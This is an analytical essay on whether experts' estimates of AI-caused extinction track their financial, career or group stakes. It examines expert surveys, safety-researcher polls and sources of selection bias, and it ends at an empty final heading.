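# Do estimates of AI catastrophe follow the stakes of the people who give them? The survey and tournament evidence

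## What counts as a stake, and how could it shape a risk estimate?

Several research groups have asked AI researchers, experienced forecasters and members of the public how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. Executives and staff of AI companies also volunteer figures in interviews and posts. The answers vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives a range from 99.99%, the figure of the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, that such an outcome is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". There are no past cases to check these estimates against, so readers tend to look at the people who give them. Many of these people own shares in an AI company, live on grants for AI safety work, or have built a reputation on a high or low estimate.

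A stake is anything a person could gain or lose if others believe their estimate, such as money, a career, a reputation, or standing in a group with a shared view. Estimates may turn out to follow stakes, but whether the stakes cause the estimates is a separate and harder question.

### Who suspects whom

Some suspect that people in the AI business play down the danger. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compared them to the tobacco representatives who for years assured the public that cigarettes were safe. He argued that people whose stock options, funding and prestige depend on unobstructed AI development will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and have reason to fear that any concession will lead to a slowdown or a ban.

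The opposite charge, that AI companies benefit from talking up the risks, also starts from the comparison with cigarette makers. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that twentieth-century businesses defended themselves by sowing doubt about risks, whereas the large AI companies flood public debate with potential future ones. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, are both eyeing trillion-dollar stock-market listings and need investors to believe in an exceptionally powerful technology, and that warning it could end civilisation makes it sound powerful. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* lists other motives that critics allege, and rejects them all. They include distraction from present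 harms such as plagiarism and water use, and regulatory capture, meaning rules that leave the market to a few well-connected companies. Competitors also make the charge against each other. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports such a complaint from OpenAI's chief executive, although it concerned a model's hacking ability, not extinction.

For safety researchers, the alleged stake is grant funding. Wojick's *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All*, a polemic against global AI regulation, describes groups that "raise the alarm they are being funded to address". He says the money comes largely from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and parts of which treat AI extinction as a leading priority. His evidence is a blog's count of almost half a billion dollars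 from one funder to 36 groups, which doesn't show whether any recipient changed an estimate to get the money. People who leave AI companies in protest may also benefit from doing so. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, but adds that these rewards do not invalidate the warnings.

Sceptics have stakes too. Academic AI researchers depend on the standing and funding of their field. Yampolskiy reports that senior researchers got in touch about a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they worried about its effect on that funding. Astral Codex Ten points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company.

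### Conflict of interest

*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a National Academies chapter on doctors and biomedical researchers, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For someone who estimates AI risk, the primary interest is an accurate answer. Secondary interests include financial gain, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends and colleagues. Ethics rules concentrate on money because officials can count it and regulate it more fairly. The chapter does not treat money as necessarily more corrupting than the other interests.

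On this definition, a doctor who takes a drug company's fees has a conflict of interest whether or not her prescriptions change. The committee thought that outsiders can rarely establish what influenced her decisions. It also pointed to research suggesting that small gifts may sway decisions and that a person may not notice the influence. So we can't tell whether an engineer's shares in an AI company lowered her risk estimate just from knowing that she owns them or that she is sincere.

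*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses a wider definition, from the ethicists Michael Davis and Andrew Stark, that counts any influence, loyalty, concern or emotion that tends to make judgment less reliable. Some writers on medical ethics resist the wider definition because focusing on beliefs and commitments can draw attention away from money. For AI risk, the wider definition is hard to avoid because half of the suspicions concern reputation and belonging.

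Evidence from medicine also gives some reason to think that stakes could influence conclusions. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions as studies with no industry funding. This does not show that the funding caused the difference, since companies may choose to pay for studies that look likely to succeed.

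*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the campaign site for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, correctly argues that executives' schemes have no bearing on whether AI will kill people. But when readers cannot judge the technical arguments and want to rely on an expert's estimate instead, the value of that estimate as evidence depends on what produced it.

### The measures of risk

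The informal term p(doom) means a person's probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster, often with no date or exact definition. According to Axios, some people who use it mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", and that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at the same company, has given more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. Readers can't tell from these figures whether the two men disagree, because the outcomes are defined differently.

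In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined an AI catastrophe as an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of people die within five years, and AI extinction as AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. Some surveys of AI researchers ask instead about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes outcomes where humanity survives but is permanently powerless. A group that answers the broader question can give a higher estimate without being more worried.

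The choice between median and mean matters as much. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. Opinions about AI risk often follow this pattern, with many low answers and a few very high ones.

The tournament compared domain experts with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics and economics a year or so ahead. The superforecasters gave much lower estimates of AI risk than the experts. Few superforecasters earn a living from AI, which makes them an appealing comparison group, but money is only one kind of stake.

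### Predictions that could fail

The two comparisons with tobacco companies imply opposite biases in the same people. If company staff give lower estimates than academics, the result fits Yampolskiy's account, and if they give higher ones, it fits Kayser-Bril's. Hubinger's case shows how easily either a high or a low estimate can be attributed to a company's interests. He gave his figure in September 2026 in support of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned with a warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios found that many commentators treated the post as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing before the company's listing. If he had called the danger negligible, critics could easily have accused him of protecting profits.

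A suspicion becomes testable when its holder names the group, the comparison and the direction before seeing the data. The four main ones could take this form:

| Suspicion | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff protect profits | Staff give lower estimates than similar researchers elsewhere, and those with more equity give the lowest | Estimates do not vary with equity |
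| Companies advertise through fear | Executives give higher figures in public than in private | Private figures are as high or higher |
| Safety researchers protect grants and status | Estimates rise once a person depends on safety funding | Estimates were already as high before |
| Sceptics defend their field | Researchers who depend on AI funding give lower estimates than equally informed outsiders | The two groups agree |

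What little evidence of this kind exists counts against the advertising theory. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, says that AI companies discourage current staff from discussing extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, so former staff give most of the interviews. A company that wanted to sell through fear would encourage its staff to talk about extinction. Big Technology adds that the warnings invite pauses and could hurt both companies' listings, so they would fail as marketing.

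Astral Codex Ten cites what the executives said before they had AI companies to promote. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014, before he had any AI business, and Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology. These dates are good evidence against owning an AI company having created the belief, but weaker evidence about the size of anyone's estimate today. The sample is also poor, because a blogger picked these three famous men to support his case.

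They also don't address Serazio's view that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". That version of the theory is about how warnings affect buyers and investors. It predicts nothing about the estimates, so no survey can confirm it.

### Four routes to a gap

Suppose a survey finds that staff of safety organisations give higher estimates than other researchers. A stake is one possible cause among four.

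An **incentive effect** is a change in someone's stated estimate caused by their stake. The stake may change what they believe, as in Yampolskiy's account, or only what they say. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). His reason for leaving suggests that a job can restrict what people say without changing what they believe.

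A **selection effect** arises when people who already hold a view join a group, stay in it, or answer surveys on its behalf. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, dismisses the extinction scenarios as science fiction, but told Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that companies are tempted to use them because they help to "recruit certain types of folks". If he is right, a company that began talking about doom as a strategy would fill up with people who sincerely believe in it.

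In a **knowledge effect**, one group has information or training that the other lacks, and both sides claim this advantage. Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are not safety researchers, and that knowing how to build a system does not make someone an expert in its dangers. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* relays the converse complaint from Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, that most of the alarmed insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect the disaster to come. Establishing either claim would give a reader a reason to trust one group's estimate over the other's, whereas establishing an incentive effect would not.

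**Group influence** means that people adopt the views of those around them. Lichtenberg describes two mechanisms in his account of the public reaction to Coxon. In an information cascade, so many people have visibly endorsed a belief that later observers reasonably copy them and set their own judgment aside. In an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, repetition alone makes a claim seem more plausible. Either can spread true claims as readily as false ones, and could occur in a laboratory or university department as well as on social media. A researcher who copies her colleagues has a stake in the answer if she fears their scorn, but not if she simply takes their agreement as evidence, and her estimate may be the same in both cases.

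### One hundred graduates

An invented example shows how much selection alone can raise a group's risk estimates. Of 100 graduates, 20 believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30%, and the other 80 believe that it is 2%. Half of the worried group and 5% of the unworried group take jobs at safety organisations. Of these 14 staff, 10 say 30% and 4 say 2%, so their median estimate is 30% and their mean is 22%.

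Among the 86 graduates who went elsewhere, 10 say 30% and 76 say 2%, for a median of 2% and a mean of about 5%. The two groups' medians differ by a factor of 15, even though nobody changed their mind, shaded an answer to please an employer, or learned anything at work.

Selection can also happen when people decide whether to answer the survey. If all 10 worried people outside the safety organisations reply but only 19 of the 76 unworried ones do, the mean estimate for outsiders rises from about 5% to about 12%, again without anyone changing their opinion.

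In a second case, only 10 of the 100 graduates believe 30% at the outset, and the other 90 believe 2%. Safety organisations hire 14 people, all from the 90, and after a year in the job 10 of the 14 have moved up to 30%. The staff are again split into 10 people at 30% and 4 at 2%, and the 86 outsiders into 10 at 30% and 76 at 2%. A survey taken at that point would return the same figures as in the first case, although here the job changed the minds of most of the people who took it.

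### Data that would separate the routes

To tell the two cases apart, we would need a record of what the graduates believed before they were hired. Bosten and Kleinberg propose a similar design for research on language software, comparing the same authors' output before and after they join a company. A study of risk estimates would also need to include people who stayed where they were, because AI advances quickly and everyone's estimate may drift over the same year.

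Such a comparison removes selection on earlier beliefs but can't separate the other three routes, since a new employee acquires shares, inside information and new colleagues at about the same time. A change of stake within the same job, such as a sale of shares or the loss of a grant, would be better evidence. Resignations make a poor natural experiment because people's beliefs affect whether they leave. According to Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. His alarm led him to risk the money, so his case shows that one person's belief outweighed his stake. Colleagues whose shares had made them less worried would have had no such reason to leave.

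Job labels are a crude substitute for stakes. Bosten and Kleinberg sorted 58,687 papers by author affiliation and found that 28% had at least one industry author, but less than 3% had only industry authors. Many academics therefore work with companies, and a "university" label doesn't show whether someone receives consulting fees or hopes for a future job. Within a company, a new recruit and an early employee may have the same title but equity that differs a hundredfold. A correlation between estimates and the amount at stake among people who do similar work would be much better evidence of an incentive effect than any gap between "industry" and "academia".

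Comparing anonymous with public answers can show whether people adjust their estimates for an audience, but not whether their stakes have influenced what they believe. A person who says 5% under her own name and 20% in a confidential survey is adjusting to an audience. If she gives 5% both times, incentives may not affect her estimate at all, or she may have talked herself into the convenient belief, which is the unconscious influence that the National Academies committee warned of.

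## Do AI researchers in industry give lower estimates than academics?

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, those in industry and those at universities gave the same median answer, a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Industry researchers should give lower figures than academics if a stake in AI companies lowers people's estimates of the danger, and higher ones if the companies mostly attract people who already expect a disaster. The survey is good evidence against a very large gap in either direction, but it can't rule out a modest one, and it covers few staff of the leading AI companies, who have the most to gain or lose.

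### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times among people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The first two rounds covered authors at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. In 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, and 15% of the people it contacted took part. The fourth round was published in September 2026 but describes what researchers thought in December 2024.

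In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers estimated the long-run effects on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%.

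Later rounds kept this question and added more direct ones. In 2023, all participants received the five-outcome question and one of three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
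| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The wording alone changes these answers. Any extinction that follows from a failure to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so the question about control should get the lower estimate. Instead, its median was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 points higher. Given the spread of the answers, chance would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time. Stakes can't explain the gap, because the team assigned the questions at random. Perhaps people find a disaster more believable when the question describes how it would happen. A three-point gap between company and university researchers would be no larger than the effect of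 this difference in wording.

The format of the question makes an even bigger difference. The mean for an "extremely bad" outcome, one of five options, was 9%, but the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances was 16.2%. This is odd, because people had to assume that the powerful machines would exist when they answered the five-outcome question, but not when they answered the extinction question. They may have given the worst outcome a lower number because their five answers had to add up to 100%.

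### How the groups compare

The appendix to the 2024 preprint breaks down the 2023 answers by respondents' employer, where they took their first degree, and how much they had thought about the subject.

| Group | Median for extinction or disempowerment | Median for "extremely bad" | Median for "extremely good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 5% | 5% | 12.75% |
| Academia | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| First degree in Asia | 10% | 5% | 15% |
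| First degree in North America | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Had thought more | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Had thought less | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Company researchers and academics did not differ on either measure of risk, so the results don't support the suspicion that company staff play down the danger. Company researchers were slightly more optimistic about good outcomes, with a median of 12.75% for an extremely good outcome against 10% among academics, and 30% against 25% for a merely good one. This could be wishful thinking, but respondents with a first degree from Asia showed the same extra optimism, so the gap might reflect where company researchers studied.

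Estimates seem to vary more with where people studied than with who employs them. The Asian-educated group had twice the median estimate for extinction and expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else. Where people took their first degree doesn't give them a financial stake in AI. The difference could come from the views of teachers and colleagues, local press coverage, or how people in different countries interpret the question.

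### Why medians get stuck at 5%

People who guess at a probability tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%. A group's median therefore stays at one round number until enough people change their answers to move it to the next. Every group in the table has a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, including those whose medians for extinction differ by a factor of two.

Comparing only the medians could hide a difference between academics and industry researchers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

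A small shift in answers can also move the median a lot. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the median for extinction or disempowerment doubled in the fourth survey, from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the extinction question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51%, which was enough to double the median. The 10% median of the Asian-educated group could reflect an equally small difference in answers.

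Surveys of the same community also give different results. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors that offered the same five outcomes. Its median for "extremely bad" was 2%, while the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys both found a median of 5% among authors at those conferences.

If a quarter of the 2023 respondents worked in industry, 38% of the company researchers and just under 50% of the academics could have put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and both medians would still have been 5%. Comparing medians would therefore miss a gap of about 12 points, which is large enough to matter.

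AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that different versions of the question produce medians of about 5%. The preprint cites this, together with the agreement between industry and academia, as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk. That conclusion does hold for the people who answered. At least half of the company researchers gave a figure of 5% or higher when they could have written 0.1% or zero. Most company researchers in this survey, unlike the tobacco representatives in Yampolskiy's comparison, did not deny the danger, even though a 5% chance of extinction would disqualify almost any other product.

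### How large a gap could the survey miss?

A comparison of means would be more sensitive, but it has limits too. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the question about AI advances, and their answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 points. If a quarter of them worked in industry, that makes about 330 company researchers and 991 academics. The standard error of the difference between the two means is then

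23 × √(1/330 + 1/991) ≈ 1.46 points.

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 2.9 points. Even if the two groups' sample means were identical, the true difference could be almost 3 points in either direction, nearly a fifth of the overall mean of 16.2%. If a stake in AI halved the estimates of everyone in one group, the difference would be obvious, but a reduction of a tenth would be too small to detect.

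The result does not depend much on the assumed share of respondents in industry. The margin is about 2.5 points if the share is half and about 4.1 if it is a tenth. Grace and colleagues have posted anonymised data from the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If the files record each person's type of employer, anyone could use the real share and compare the two groups' means directly.

### Who counts as industry?

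The "industry" category includes both an engineer with valuable shares in Anthropic and a researcher who improves route planning for a delivery firm. Only the engineer has much to lose if the public comes to see advanced AI as too dangerous to build. Grouping such people together would dilute any effect of large stakes on the estimates.

The people with the largest stakes are also hard to reach through a survey of published authors. Portfolio reports that the team behind the fourth survey thought it probably under-represented researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey finds its participants. The 2023 survey found its participants the same way.

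Suppose that a tenth of the 330 company researchers, or 33 people, worked at frontier companies in 2023, and that their stakes had cut their mean estimate from 16% to 8%. The mean for industry as a whole would fall by only 0.8 points. Even if all 33 had answered zero, it would fall by 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. Comparing the 33 directly with the academics would give a margin of about 8 points, barely small enough to detect the halving. These numbers are invented, but the true share working at frontier companies would have to be much larger before a survey of this kind could test whether stakes lower estimates there.

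The academic group has the opposite problem, because some of its members have company ties. Bosten and Kleinberg found that many papers in language research have both university and company authors. If half the academics had the same interests as company staff, and those interests lowered estimates by 4 points, the survey would show a gap of only 2 points between the sectors.

Professors and company researchers also share a stake, since both have spent years on AI and would suffer if governments restricted it or the public turned against it. If that led both groups to play down the risk equally, their estimates would match and both would be too low. In 2023, 55% of the respondents who were asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. They may be right, since they know the research better than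 the public does, but people who wanted to defend their field would also say this.

Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome. This is mild evidence against the idea that researchers protect their field, because senior researchers have usually invested more of their careers and reputations in AI than doctoral students have, so we'd expect them to be more defensive. But senior researchers also know more and started out at a different time, which complicates the comparison.

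Company researchers might give lower estimates because they own shares, but higher ones because they see powerful systems before anyone else does. Both effects could be strong and still cancel out, leaving no gap between their estimates and those of academics.

The invitations said that the results would be anonymous, so the survey is a poor test of the claim that executives exaggerate the danger in public to impress investors. It is a better test of Guerrero-Saade's suggestion that talk of doom attracts recruits who believe in it. If that had happened across the industry, company researchers should have been more worried than academics. It could still have happened at two or three companies without affecting the industry median.

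### Researchers who have thought more about the danger

The preprint also compares researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines with those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little". The median estimate for extinction was 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less. Those who had thought more may have understood the arguments better. Grace and colleagues note that people may also think a lot about a danger because they are already concerned about it, which would make the gap a selection effect.

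One table in the preprint makes this gap look enormous. It lists the share of each group that gave a probability above 10%:

| Outcome | Had thought less (621 people) | Had thought more (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 68% | 41% |
| Extremely bad | 34% | 71% |

The table's 71% is incompatible with the preprint's other results, so the table is not good evidence that researchers who think about the subject are twice as likely to be seriously worried. Among those who had thought more, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, so at least half answered 5% or less, and 71% of the group cannot have answered more than 10%.

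The total for the whole sample leads to the same conclusion. Of the 2,704 people who answered the five-outcome question, 38%, or about 1,030, put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome. According to the table, about 1,000 of them were in the two groups, which leaves fewer than 30 among the other 970 or so respondents (about 3%). Those respondents had presumably thought about the subject more than one group and less than the other, so it would be very strange if almost none of them gave an estimate that high.

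The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the 41% and the 71%. The 41% is also impossible in its current place, because the median for an extremely good outcome among those who had thought more was 15%, so at least half of them gave 15% or more. Swapping the two numbers back resolves both conflicts and makes the share of worried people among the remaining respondents 37%, which is between 34% and 41%.

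The group that had thought less had a median of 10% for an extremely good outcome, so the 68% can't be the share who answered more than 10%, though it could be the share who answered 10% or more. The preprint blurs this distinction elsewhere, describing the same results as "greater than" 10% in one place and "10% or higher" in another.

The swap is inferred from the arithmetic. In the discussion section of the 2025 journal version, Grace and colleagues say that participants who had thought more gave higher credence to extremely bad outcomes. Their statement holds whether the correct figure is 71% or 41%.

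With the numbers exchanged, the gap in the share of worried researchers shrinks from 37 points to 7, give or take about 5. The table as printed suggests that people who had thought more were much less hopeful about extremely good outcomes, but after the swap they are slightly more hopeful, at 71% against 68%. They would then expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad, which fits their higher medians for both extinction and an extremely good outcome.

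Company and university researchers may differ in how much they have thought about the long-run effects of AI, and that alone could produce a gap between them. On the corrected figures, this effect is small. If 60% of company researchers but only 40% of academics were in the group that had thought more, and the rest were in the group that had thought less, the share of worried people would differ by less than 2 points. If the 71% were correct, even a small difference in reflection would noticeably affect the comparison.

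### When researchers choose their own worries

Researchers who give extinction a 5% or 10% chance when asked in a survey may rarely think about it otherwise. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, by a University College London team, that included an open question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

This does not necessarily contradict the ESPAI. As Portfolio points out, the two surveys used different samples and methods, and a person can take a remote danger seriously while other problems come to mind first. The ESPAI respondents show the same order of priorities. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, but it was not their most common worry. In the fourth survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful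 AI whose goals are badly set.

An open question is useful for studying stakes because it doesn't prompt respondents to think about extinction. But only 3% of the 4,000 respondents, or 120 people, raised the subject, so it is a weak test of whether sectors differ. If a quarter of the sample worked in industry, the difference between sectors would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The survey could easily miss a true rate that was 40% higher in one sector than in the other.

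The journal version of the ESPAI paper also cites a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. In the 2023 ESPAI, which included researchers from both sectors, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. These similar results are consistent with academics and company researchers holding much the same views, but the questions differ too much for the four-point gap to mean anything.

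Questions about policy might reveal more, because company staff have a direct interest in the answer. Many would lose money if governments slowed AI down, but not if AI researchers settled on a risk of 10% instead of 5%. The 2023 survey asked which global rate of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. If company researchers chose "faster" much more often than academics with the same estimate of the risk, that would suggest their stakes affect their views on policy, even if the two groups' risk estimates don't differ.

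## What do staff of AI companies and AI safety organisations say?

AI safety researchers give much higher estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe than AI researchers in general, though the few surveys of them also show wide disagreement. We know much less about the views of the people who build the systems, because we have found no representative, anonymous poll of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Instead, we have executives' remarks, interviews, an open letter and a series of resignations, none of which can establish the average view within a company.

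### Safety researchers before ChatGPT

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research charity known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They included staff of MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and university centres in Oxford and Berkeley, and people who had recently left OpenAI. The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied. Their median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and their means were about 30% and 40%.

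Answers to the second question varied widely by employer:

| Employer named by the respondent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Any employer except MIRI, including OpenAI (22 people) | 28% | 26% |
| None (17 people) | 45% | 35% |

MIRI's respondents gave unusually high estimates. OpenAI's respondents had the same median as the wider group of people outside MIRI, so there is no sign that working for a company lowered their answers. At least five people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had no product to sell, answered between about 10% and 15%, well below OpenAI's median. But these groups are tiny, and the OpenAI respondents studied long-term risk, which most of the company's staff did not. MIRI's high estimates could also arise without any incentive effect, since people who thought the danger was small had little reason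 to work there.

A different team put a similar question to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, received 75 replies, and published the results in 2021. The median probability they gave for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The survey defined such a catastrophe as extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. It included catastrophes caused by wars and deliberate misuse as well as by systems that go wrong, so it should have produced higher figures than Bensinger's second question, but its median was a third as high.

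The share of MIRI staff explains little of this gap. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey, but leaving out all five only lowers his mean from 40% to 35%. The answer format may have mattered more. The 2020 team offered 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal, whereas Bensinger let people write any number. He also acknowledged that his well-known pessimism might have influenced some respondents. Two surveys of overlapping groups, nine months apart, produced medians that differ by a factor of three, so a gap of that size between a company and a charity would prove little if the two figures came from different surveys.

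In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents also said that since their first year in the field they had lowered their estimate for AI safety's best-known scenario, in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world. This is mild evidence against the suspicion that safety researchers exaggerate to protect their grants, because if they did, their estimates should rise once they depend on safety funding. But the respondents were relying on memory, and some had probably come to worry about other scenarios instead.

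The team also asked about a world in which people aligned with effective altruism and related movements did no further work on AI safety. The median estimate of the risk was 25% for that world and 10% for the real one. Respondents therefore thought that work by people much like themselves would greatly reduce the risk. People who wanted to justify their funding would say this, but so would people who had chosen the job because they expected it to help.

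### Safety leaders in 2026

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and are now mainly of historical interest. The closest recent equivalent, from February 2026, covers attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Nine people said 70% or more.

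The lowest answer in the group, 5%, equalled the median among AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI. Part of this difference comes from the question, since the summit survey asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, and at least one respondent was thinking mostly of events such as nuclear war. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was the larger risk.

Selection probably accounts for much of the rest. The organisers warned that people who work on these risks have usually already concluded that the risks are serious. One critic said that the organisers invite people who largely share an outlook, give them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then poll them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The critic was mainly complaining about the attendees' views on where to spend money, but such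 group influence could also affect their probability estimates.

Even so, these people disagreed with one another about as much as AI researchers in general do. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 points, compared with 23 points for the ESPAI question about AI advances. Safety leaders have not settled on a common figure, but a shared interest in protecting their funding or status could still have raised all of their answers from different starting points.

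### Experts compared by role

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put safety researchers, academics and industry staff through the same questionnaire. He received 111 responses, from about a tenth of the people he contacted. Instead of asking for probabilities, he asked how far people agreed with nine statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". These were the average answers to four of them:

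| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry staff were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, as one would expect if they were protecting profits. But they were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, although people protecting profits might be expected to call it one. Neither result is strong evidence, because the published averages fit a sample of only about 14 people in industry and 7 in safety. With about 57 academics and the spread of answers Field reports, the 0.3-point gap between industry staff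 and academics on whether the risks are overstated has a margin of error of about 0.7 points.

Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.7 points on that statement, with a margin of about 0.9, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey, and Field was a fellow there. The seven may be more like one another than like safety researchers elsewhere.

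Agreement scales are also hard to translate into probabilities. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could easily agree with both if they find 5% alarming and think that people who say 50% are exaggerating.

Field's main finding is that the people who knew least about safety research worried least. People were less likely to call the risks overstated if they were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. In ESPAI, researchers who had thought more about the subject also tended to be more worried.

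The correlation is only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Seven worried safety researchers who all knew the term could produce much of a correlation this small by themselves. People who think the danger is remote also have little reason to learn the vocabulary, so their lack of concern may cause their unfamiliarity rather than result from it.

One part of the survey could separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about powerful technology and one an ordinary news article about AI misuse, and then asked about the same statements again. If people were unconcerned mainly because they didn't know the arguments, the warnings should have raised concern more than the news article did. Opinions hardly changed, and he could not distinguish the effects of the texts from chance. However,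 each text took less than five minutes to read, which is not enough time to learn the subject well.

### Figures from executives and staff

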